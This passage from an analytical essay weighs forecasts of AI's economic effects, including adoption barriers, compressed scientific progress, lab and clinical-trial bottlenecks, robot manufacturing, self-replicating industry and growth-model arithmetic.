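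Aschenbrenner replies that the comparison with factories fails once an AI can join a company as a remote worker does. A company doesn't have to rebuild its office to hire one. The new employee gets an account, reads the documents, joins the calls and asks questions. If an AI could do the same, it would adapt to the organisation, which would hardly need to change. Epoch's trial is close to a direct test of this idea, since each model had what a new employee would have, and the models failed. But they failed because their work wasn't good enough, not because Epoch had to reorganise, so the result gives more reason to doubt the models' present ability than to doubt that companies could adopt them easily.

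Others argue that competition will push firms to adopt AI. A law firm that refuses to use AI may lose clients to one that charges half as much, and founders can build new firms around AI from the start, just as the first factories designed for electric motors had no old layout to change. This pressure is strong in software and advertising but much weaker in courts, public schools and hospitals, where people cannot easily go elsewhere and licensing rules keep newcomers out.

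Copying could also make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle. Once one AI system has learned to read a certain kind of scan, every copy can have the skill, so such knowledge might be hard to acquire only the first time. This works best for knowledge that is the same everywhere. A copy that has learned how one bank approves loans doesn't know how another does it, and the first bank may forbid the developer to pass on what the copy learned there. Copies also share mistakes, which gives regulators and insurers a reason to move slowly.

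The figures on use so far partly support both sides. In October 2026 Stewart reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, which is fast for any technology. But people can ask a chatbot questions every day without delegating any work to it. Delegation has gone furthest inside AI companies. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers often run several coding agents at once, and that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

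The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in the companies that build AI, so AI research could become fully automated years before medicine or law. Their view is therefore a better reason to expect slow effects on the economy than slow progress in AI. The systems this research produces might also be good at overcoming these obstacles, for example by learning an unfamiliar job from a few days of observation, though they could do little to speed up legislation.

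### Work that may stay with people

Some jobs would stay human for a long time even if AI could do every task on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most jobs, since using a computer is only one of their many tasks. For example, a head teacher has to calm angry parents in person, which is harder to automate than the school timetable may be.

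In other work, customers want a person. Chess programs have been better than any human player for decades, but people still watch human champions because they want to see what a person can do. The same may hold for actors, athletes, priests and some therapists. It is hard to predict how far such preferences extend. Travellers once relied on travel agents and mostly stopped when booking online became cheaper, so a preference for human service may be weak when that service costs more.

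The law reserves other work for people. Jurors and elected officials have to be human, and American courts have held that only a person can be named as the inventor on a patent. With some exceptions, European data-protection law gives people the right not to have a computer alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly serious effects. In many countries, only a licensed professional can prescribe a drug or approve the design of a bridge.

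Such rules may protect the role but not most of the work in it. If a doctor must approve every prescription, but AI cuts the doctor's time per case from thirty minutes to two, one doctor can handle 15 times as many cases. A country could keep the rule and still need far fewer doctors, unless cheaper care led patients to ask for much more of it.

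## Developing new technologies

AI that took over existing jobs would make many services cheaper, but in this argument the largest changes come from new inventions. Aschenbrenner expects a twentieth century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, estimate that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, starting soon after AI contributes as much to research as people do. If history had run at that speed from 1925, people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

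In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of explosive technological progress at 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty.

### From AI effort to years of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast the number of AI researchers could grow. In under three years, the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens, or roughly tenfold a year. The compute available for inference grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI copies grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

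They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. AI reaches parity when its contribution equals that of all human researchers combined. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at that point and there is no software intelligence explosion, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over a decade. (One passage gives ten billion, but their table and growth rate imply ten million.) In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

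They also say that AI effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human effort. That figure comes from dividing 2,400% annual growth by 4%, which exaggerates the difference. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort would double about 80 times as often.

The conservative scenario doesn't depend on the fastest trends continuing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. If that rate held for a decade, the same spending would buy about a million times as much work.

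To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The parallelization penalty λ is 0.75. The number β, set at 2.4, measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. In this calculation, "a century of progress" therefore means getting about 3.5 times as much output from the same labour and equipment. It doesn't guarantee any particular invention.

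Fitting that century into ten years takes three steps.

1. To make progress ten times as fast at once, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. To maintain the new pace, effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade.
3. Multiplying the two gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

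If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, they estimate it must grow roughly 1,000-fold. The conservative scenario provides 10,000 times more than that, which they calculate would bring over three hundred years of progress in the decade.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The value of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise it, the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Each researcher in 2020 therefore added about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as one in 1930.

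How quickly ideas get harder to find depends on the field. Research effort rose 18-fold to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, which is only about 15% more effort for each doubling of transistors. For the economy as a whole, the formula implies that each doubling of productivity takes about nine times as much effort as the one before (2^(2.4/0.75)). These figures aren't directly comparable, because doubling the transistors on a chip benefits an economy much less than doubling its overall productivity.

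Extra researchers could offset either effect. With the same λ, fitting those 43 years of chip progress into 4.3 years would have taken 21.5 times as many researchers at every stage, reaching about 390 times the 1971 effort by the end. A ten-million-fold increase would be far more than enough, so the increasing difficulty of finding ideas is a weak objection on its own.

A better objection is that the formula may not hold for such a large increase in effort. The historical evidence covers a 20-fold rise, and the forecast extends it to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative that they credit to Trammell. It assumes that extra researchers first take on the work that is easiest to do in parallel, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the speed of progress.

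The two formulas agree about small changes to today's effort but give very different results for large ones. If ideas did not get harder to find, ten million times the effort would make progress about 180,000 times as fast under the standard formula but only 13 times as fast under the alternative. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if ideas also get harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

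### When laboratories don't grow

Research also takes physical work and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by modeling research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is all physical inputs. If P stays fixed, the same three steps require about 7,400 times as much thinking, which they round up to 10,000. Even the conservative scenario provides a thousand times more than that.

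But this formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and laboratories, meaning that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. The table shows what ten million times as much thinking would do at first under other assumptions, with the number of laboratories fixed.

| How well thinking replaces physical work | Increase in research effort | Initial speed of progress |
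|---|---|---|
| Research needs only thinking | 10 million times | 180,000 times |
| Elasticity of 1, as in their formula | 80,000 times | 4,700 times |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking could not improve on the result in the last row. Nobody has measured the elasticity for research with this much thinking, and it probably differs between fields. The forecast of a century in a decade therefore depends much more on what thinking can replace than on how many copies there are.

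### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) approaches the same problem without a formula. In economics, the marginal return to labour is how much one more worker adds when nothing else changes. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task and what else would limit a very intelligent researcher. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

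Amodei, who used to work in biology, predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. That period would begin once there are millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

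He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel.

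CRISPR is good evidence that a missing idea can delay a field for decades. But it was chosen in hindsight, and there is no list of ideas that looked just as promising and failed. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have better laboratories, so their record doesn't separate the effect of talent from that of equipment.

An AI system has proposed an explanation that took a laboratory years to find. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to the company's AI agent Co-Scientist. Within two days it suggested five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the team's own. Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years, though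 they would still have had to test it. One success doesn't show how often the agent's first choice is right.

Amodei is open to the idea that 1,000 years of progress could happen in five to ten years, but doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because too many of the instruments researchers design and the animal experiments they run would have to work the first time.

### What thinking can save

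Better thinking can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose 1,000 explanations fit the existing data, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. Ruling out one explanation at a time could take 83 years. If each experiment instead splits the remaining explanations in half, ten are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. No intelligence could guarantee an answer with fewer. A laboratory with enough equipment might run all ten at once if none of the designs depends on an earlier result, but this would still take a month.

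Instruments and materials can be scarce even when ideas are plentiful. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers this problem. Accelerators and telescopes have limited hours, and a specimen may need preparation and a safety review before anyone can study it. Simulations can rule out weak candidates first, so researchers use the available hours on better ones. But researchers can trust a simulation only as far as they have checked it against measurements.

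Automated laboratories could provide more hours of lab work, but so far they do only a narrow range of it. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate. They can also be too expensive for many researchers. DeBardeleben expects them to help most in fields with standardised specimens and procedures, and least in fields that depend on unique observations.

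Some biological experiments have to wait for cells to grow or animals to age. A cell line that divides once a day takes 20 days to grow from one cell to a million, and a test of whether a drug lengthens a mouse's life can take years. Researchers could sometimes use a simulation or tissue in a dish instead. Amodei thinks ageing research may most need reliable biomarkers, such as a blood test that shows early whether a treatment works. AI could search existing health records for candidates, but confirming that a biomarker still predicts lifespan under a new treatment may take many years of observation.

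MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to learn a lot by reanalysing old results, and the CRISPR story suggests that there is more to find in them. But some data don't exist yet, and at some point a new measurement is more useful than another round of thinking. DeBardeleben describes an AI system that built a network of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts no longer took it further from where it had started, though it kept finding new links between them. Particle physicists may already have reached the point where they need new measurements more than new ideas, since they have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligence might help them most by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator.

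### Rentosertib and the wait for approval

Clinical trials combine several of these delays. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, it gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that regulators usually require. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if things go well.

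An AI that could design a perfect drug in a second would not shorten that wait for rentosertib, because the drug already exists. For the whole process to run at ten times its normal speed, the remaining three to four years would have to shrink to four or five months. In that time, doctors would have to enrol patients, treat them long enough to see a difference in their lungs, and watch for side effects.

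Better drugs would make trials shorter. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only a large study can detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect size, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many.

A trial that enrols 50 patients a month and follows each for a year takes 30 months with 900 patients and 14 months with 100. Follow-up accounts for 12 of those 14 months. The smaller trial is also less likely to detect rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 59% chance of appearing at least once among 900 patients, but only a 10% chance among 100.

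AI could also speed up enrolment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using it to search health records for suitable patients, which staff now do largely by hand. Companies could run more trials in parallel. If each drug has a one-in-ten chance of working, ten trials at once have a 65% chance of at least one success. But trials for the same disease compete for patients, and when they run at the same time, researchers can't use one drug's failure to design a better one for the next trial.

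Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months, as an example of fast approval. He thinks two months would have been possible, and that about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast. But COVID was an unusually favourable case because the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers could soon compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Diseases such as Alzheimer's usually develop over years, so a trial may need much longer to show that a drug slows them.

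Regulation is easier to change than biology. AI could prepare applications and answer regulators' questions within minutes, and governments could speed up approval for drugs with large benefits. But even with a better argument for changing a law, a legislature still has to vote. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fears greatly limited the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked. DeBardeleben adds that someone must take responsibility for deciding that the evidence justifies a risk, and that institutions can't hold today's AI systems accountable the way they can people.

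### What scientists report so far

Scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would let them do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that for 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

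If laboratories limit progress, we would expect the backlog to grow, as it has. But it may also contain more weak ideas, since AI makes ideas easy to produce. Checking AI output also takes up some of the time scientists save. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited through online panels that may include too many frequent AI users.

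The biologist Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, even making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the project's time. That holds for tools that help with only those stages, whereas Amodei has in mind an AI that also designs the experiments and directs the people or robots who run them.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses about 207,000 research sessions and an economic model to estimate how much further automation could go. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, and the gains are smaller in biology and chemistry because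 of laboratory work. Sixteen times the present pace would be enough to fit a century of research into a decade, but only in fields where researchers do little physical work.

In a survey of scientists by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The survey asked 250 people about an imagined discovery that would otherwise take ten years, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). It doesn't measure any speed-up so far.

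### A lopsided century

Progress may already have sped up sharply in work that can be done entirely on a computer. DeBardeleben cites a puzzle that asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a set number of links and any point can reach any other within a set number of steps. An online table lists the records for 126 versions of the puzzle. By 7 October 2026, contributors had replaced records 192 times that year, across 80 versions. DeBardeleben cautions that the older records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible.

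Even in mathematics, checking and evaluating results can become the bottleneck. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release and published 372 groups of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Specialists will need much longer to check the proofs that computers haven't verified and to work out which results matter.

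MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. They argue that because the overall rate is an average, there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, as long as fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough. They also expect researchers in slower fields to use existing equipment far more efficiently.

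The average can be misleading, though, as they acknowledge in a footnote. When a product becomes much cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements then add less to overall productivity. If software became a thousand times better while housing and medicine stayed the same, most households would soon care little about further improvements to it.

Technology could therefore advance by a century, averaged across fields, without producing most of the cures and machines people would expect from a century of progress. Amodei's forecast is harder to meet because it requires a speed-up in biology itself. Better ideas and fewer wasted experiments could provide much of that speed-up, but reaching ten times the present pace would probably also require many more laboratories, and people or robots to run them.

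## Robots, factories and economic growth

Abundant AI thinking could give people many more houses, meals and power stations only if machines also did physical work. The argument for rapid growth is that AI would learn to control robots, the robots would build more robots and factories, and output would then grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves. Economists usually call growth explosive when it reaches about 30% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

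### Whether robotics is a software problem

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that robot bodies are nearly good enough and mainly lack the software to control them. Language models could learn from internet text, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists, so developers have to start with models that already understand text and images, then train them further, partly in simulation. He expects automated AI researchers to solve this problem, so that robotics delays the physical effects of AI by a few years at most.

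The best evidence for this view comes from machines that people control remotely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have used remote arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote machines for underwater construction and surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In all these cases, a fairly crude body did skilled work because a person controlled it.

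Binder adds that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require it to predict how objects move. But predicting how a cup will fall is easier than catching it. Developers are teaching robots physical skills with recordings of people controlling machines, and these robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Those tasks are modest compared with the original proofs AI has produced in mathematics, so progress in reasoning is a poor guide to progress in handling objects.

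Sales figures also suggest that the software isn't ready. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because most humanoids could do little useful work.

Driverless cars are further along. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

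Self-driving cars support Aschenbrenner's claim that control is the hard part, since the hardware had existed for a century. They also show how long a software problem can take to solve: Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later Waymo's taxis still serve only some cities. Automated researchers might work much faster, but they would still need to find out how robots fail in real kitchens and on building sites.

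Robots wouldn't have to be as good as people to be worth buying. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of a person's speed, it would take about five and a half months. These figures leave out the costs of computing, electricity and repairs, and assume that nobody has to supervise the robot.

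### How many robots factories could build

An AI company can copy software in minutes, but a manufacturer has to build every robot. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, without help from superintelligent AI or the new robots.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Yearly rate clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | Higher rate they consider plausible |
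|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5 million to 3 million | 5 million to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2 million to 5 million | 8 million to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100 million to 200 million | 300 million to 500 million |

Building factories would take most of 2028. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though a Western firm could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

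The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison. Reducers need far less exacting factories than computer chips do, so Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were that high.

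Production has expanded like this in wartime. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before its Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. But a robot company can't order car factories to switch to making its products, as governments could with weapons during the war.

Ten million humanoid robots working nonstop at human speed would supply as many hours as about 42 million full-time workers, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. If production then doubled every year, the robots' total hours would match those of all human workers towards the end of 2036. The first few years of mass production would therefore change little in the world economy, and the later effect would depend almost entirely on whether production kept doubling.

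### Machines that build machines

Production could keep doubling if robots did the work of making robots. A set of mines, power stations, chip plants, factories and robots that could make everything it consists of would double in the time it took to make a complete copy of itself, if all its output went to expansion. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take about twice as long.

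Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated this time from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Aluminium producers, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods. Binder applied his method to 2017 American tables covering 402 industries, replacing workers with robots and chips.

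The resulting economy doubles its physical output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvests only half its output. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of everything the economy has to build. Today's economy grows much more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. They also lack the workers to staff extra factories.

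Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. If output would double every 12 months with factories that appeared instantly, it would double about every 19 months with factories that took a year to build, because factories begun earlier would keep opening. Binder finds that output would still double in well under two years with realistic delays.

Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulation, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

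Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years, several times what Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Binder models resources moving between broad industries, while Denain and Rivière count particular parts. An economy can make enough machinery in total but too few of one kind of gear, and an input-output table may not show that shortage. Such shortages tend to be temporary, so they are a better reason to expect a slow start than a permanently slow rate. The more serious uncertainty is whether robots could do every job in the production loop, including repairing one another and setting up unfamiliar equipment.

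Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this process an industrial explosion. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally factories build products atom by atom. The first phase matters because it could begin before robots are capable, with AI telling people through a phone or headset how to do skilled work.

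They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. Duckweed, a small pond plant, can double in about two days, which shows that physics allows such speeds. But duckweed needs only water, light and a few nutrients, while robots and factories would have to make computer chips. Weekly doubling also requires technology that nobody has built, whereas Binder's estimate uses factories that already exist.

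### Energy, minerals and land

The world economy cannot keep doubling for long on one planet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that the economy could grow roughly 100-fold before land or energy stopped it, even without using either more efficiently than today.

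Output would grow 100-fold in less than 18 years at 30% a year, in under seven years if it doubled annually, and in about seven weeks if it doubled weekly. The limits therefore allow a period of explosive growth but not a long one, and at the fastest forecast rates, output would reach them almost at once.

Mineral scarcity would probably slow growth before stopping it. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so if ores became ten times as costly to extract, the economy would spend roughly a tenth of its output on them. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would badly damage the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

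O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment even if AI made production cleaner. When a factory becomes more efficient, people tend to buy more of what it makes. If each unit of output did a tenth of the present damage and output grew 100-fold, total damage would be ten times what it is now. This is an argument about whether societies should allow such growth, though governments could limit growth by refusing land and permits. Binder doubts that they would all refuse, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

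### When machines replace workers

Growth theory explains why replacing labour would matter so much more than improving a tool. A common formula for national output is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23% (2^0.3). Doubling capital again adds another 23% but costs twice as much. A bakery with one baker gains a lot from its first oven and almost nothing from its tenth. Because of these diminishing returns, rich countries depend on better technology for long-run growth.

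If machines can do everything workers do, investment increases L as well as K. Doubling both doubles output, so returns no longer diminish, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = s × a − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, a is how much a unit of capital produces in a year and d is the share of capital that wears out.

The best-known result of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh comes from two scenarios in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AI and machines take over every task, within 20 years in one scenario and five in the other, and the economy then grows by 18% a year. In the model, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and a tenth of capital wears out annually. Investment is so profitable that households invest 56% of output, which gives annual growth of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%.

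The result is very sensitive to the share of output that people invest. If they invested 20%, close to the present share in rich countries, the same formula would give no growth. If they invested everything, growth would be 40% a year and output would double in about 21 months. Much of the gap between 18% a year and Binder's annual doubling therefore comes from different assumptions about how much people would reinvest.

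Korinek and Suh also show that automating every task raises output only as far as the supply of machines allows. If an economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, output only doubles, but with ten times as much capital as labour, it rises 11-fold. Wages rise at first, as people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, but later collapse to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

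Erdil and Besiroglu reach explosive growth with a smaller investment share because they assume cheaper machine workers. They estimate that the chips needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000 and that the resulting AI worker is as productive as an average American. The economy could then grow by more than 30% a year by investing a fifth of its output, even without new technology. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the chips cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce to reach that growth rate. The estimate uses 2023 prices, and computing has become much cheaper since, but it leaves out the cost of the robot's body.

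New ideas could make growth accelerate instead of settling at a constant rate, because more output funds more research and an idea can improve every factory at once. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. An economy that doubled its machines, workers and research together would then produce about 2.5 times as much, and could invest more in the next round. In their calculation, this loop works even if scarce land and energy mean that doubling the physical inputs multiplies output by only 1.6.

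A fixed resource eventually ends growth in Korinek and Suh's model as well. Suppose a tenth of all income goes to the owners of minerals, and nobody can produce more minerals. Each tenfold increase in capital then lowers its return by about a fifth. If returns start at 50% a year and people stop adding capital when they reach 14%, capital can still grow more than 100,000-fold. It can grow this much because the formula assumes that machines can substitute for minerals without limit. If every machine needed a certain weight of copper, growth would end much sooner.

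### Weak links

The most important objection is that machines might replace people in most tasks but not all. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses lectures and papers by the economist Charles Jones, who compares the economy to the space shuttle Challenger. One failed rubber seal destroyed the shuttle in 1986, although many thousands of its other parts were sound. Production also has weak links, tasks that limit total output however well everything else goes.

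How severe this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts.

Suppose 90% of tasks become free, the amount of work on the remaining 10% doesn't change, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If each tenth of the tasks initially accounts for a tenth of the cost of output, nine tenths of that cost disappears and output rises tenfold. It can't rise further because the remaining tasks are as scarce as before.

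Whether output rises further depends on what happens to the people who did the automated tasks. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times as many workers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

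Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold example assumes that everyone moves into the remaining work. That is harder than the formula implies, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a week and some of the work may require rare talent. But the first column is too pessimistic for the long run, because most people who lost their jobs would look for other work. A 100-fold increase over 17 years would still be explosive growth, but over 80 years it would average only about 6% a year.

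Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use shares of cost, which are easier to observe than shares of tasks. If AI made all software free and unlimited, with nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 2%, because software is about 2% of the economy. If AI did the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of output, output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be just under 20%.

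These small numbers explain how computers could improve so much without transforming economic growth. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. Someone in 1970 who foresaw the faster computers but not the weak links might have predicted explosive growth.

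But computers left many tasks to people, and the forecast of explosive growth concerns machines that leave few or none. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that machines would have learned the task by then too. The disagreement is partly about whether a 20-fold rise counts as being held back, and partly about whether the last tasks are merely difficult or are ones that only a person can do, such as comforting a frightened patient who wants human company.

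Automating the last tasks would raise output much more than automating the first. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over the same number of tasks every year, output grows slowly at first and then very fast, as the final bottlenecks disappear. Decades of modest growth would therefore be weak evidence against explosive growth later.

### What drives each forecast

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the model that many later ones build on. In it, nearly complete automation can produce only ordinary growth, because spending shifts to whatever remains hard to automate. Growth can also explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The model alone can't be used to predict which will happen, because the pace of automation is one of its inputs.

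Jones and Tonetti estimate that from 1950 to 2023, machines got better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

They then project two futures. In the first, machines improve as they have across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite output is impossible, so this result means only that the model breaks down.

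In the slow scenario, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do 97% of tasks or all of them. These estimates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks firms automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. More importantly, the slow scenario assumes that AI continues the past pattern of automation, which believers in AGI deny.

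Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from computing power instead. Investors pay for chips and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. A user can choose how much computing power full automation would take, how easily tasks replace one another and how quickly firms can build. Displaced workers either all move to other tasks or all leave the workforce. The model has no separate category for manual work, so enough computing power automates plumbing as well as accounting. It is useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, but it can't show whether robots will be hard to make.

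| Forecast | Assumption that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Whether any essential task stays with people | Ordinary growth if so, a possible explosion if not |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers are cheap and replace people in most tasks | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 |
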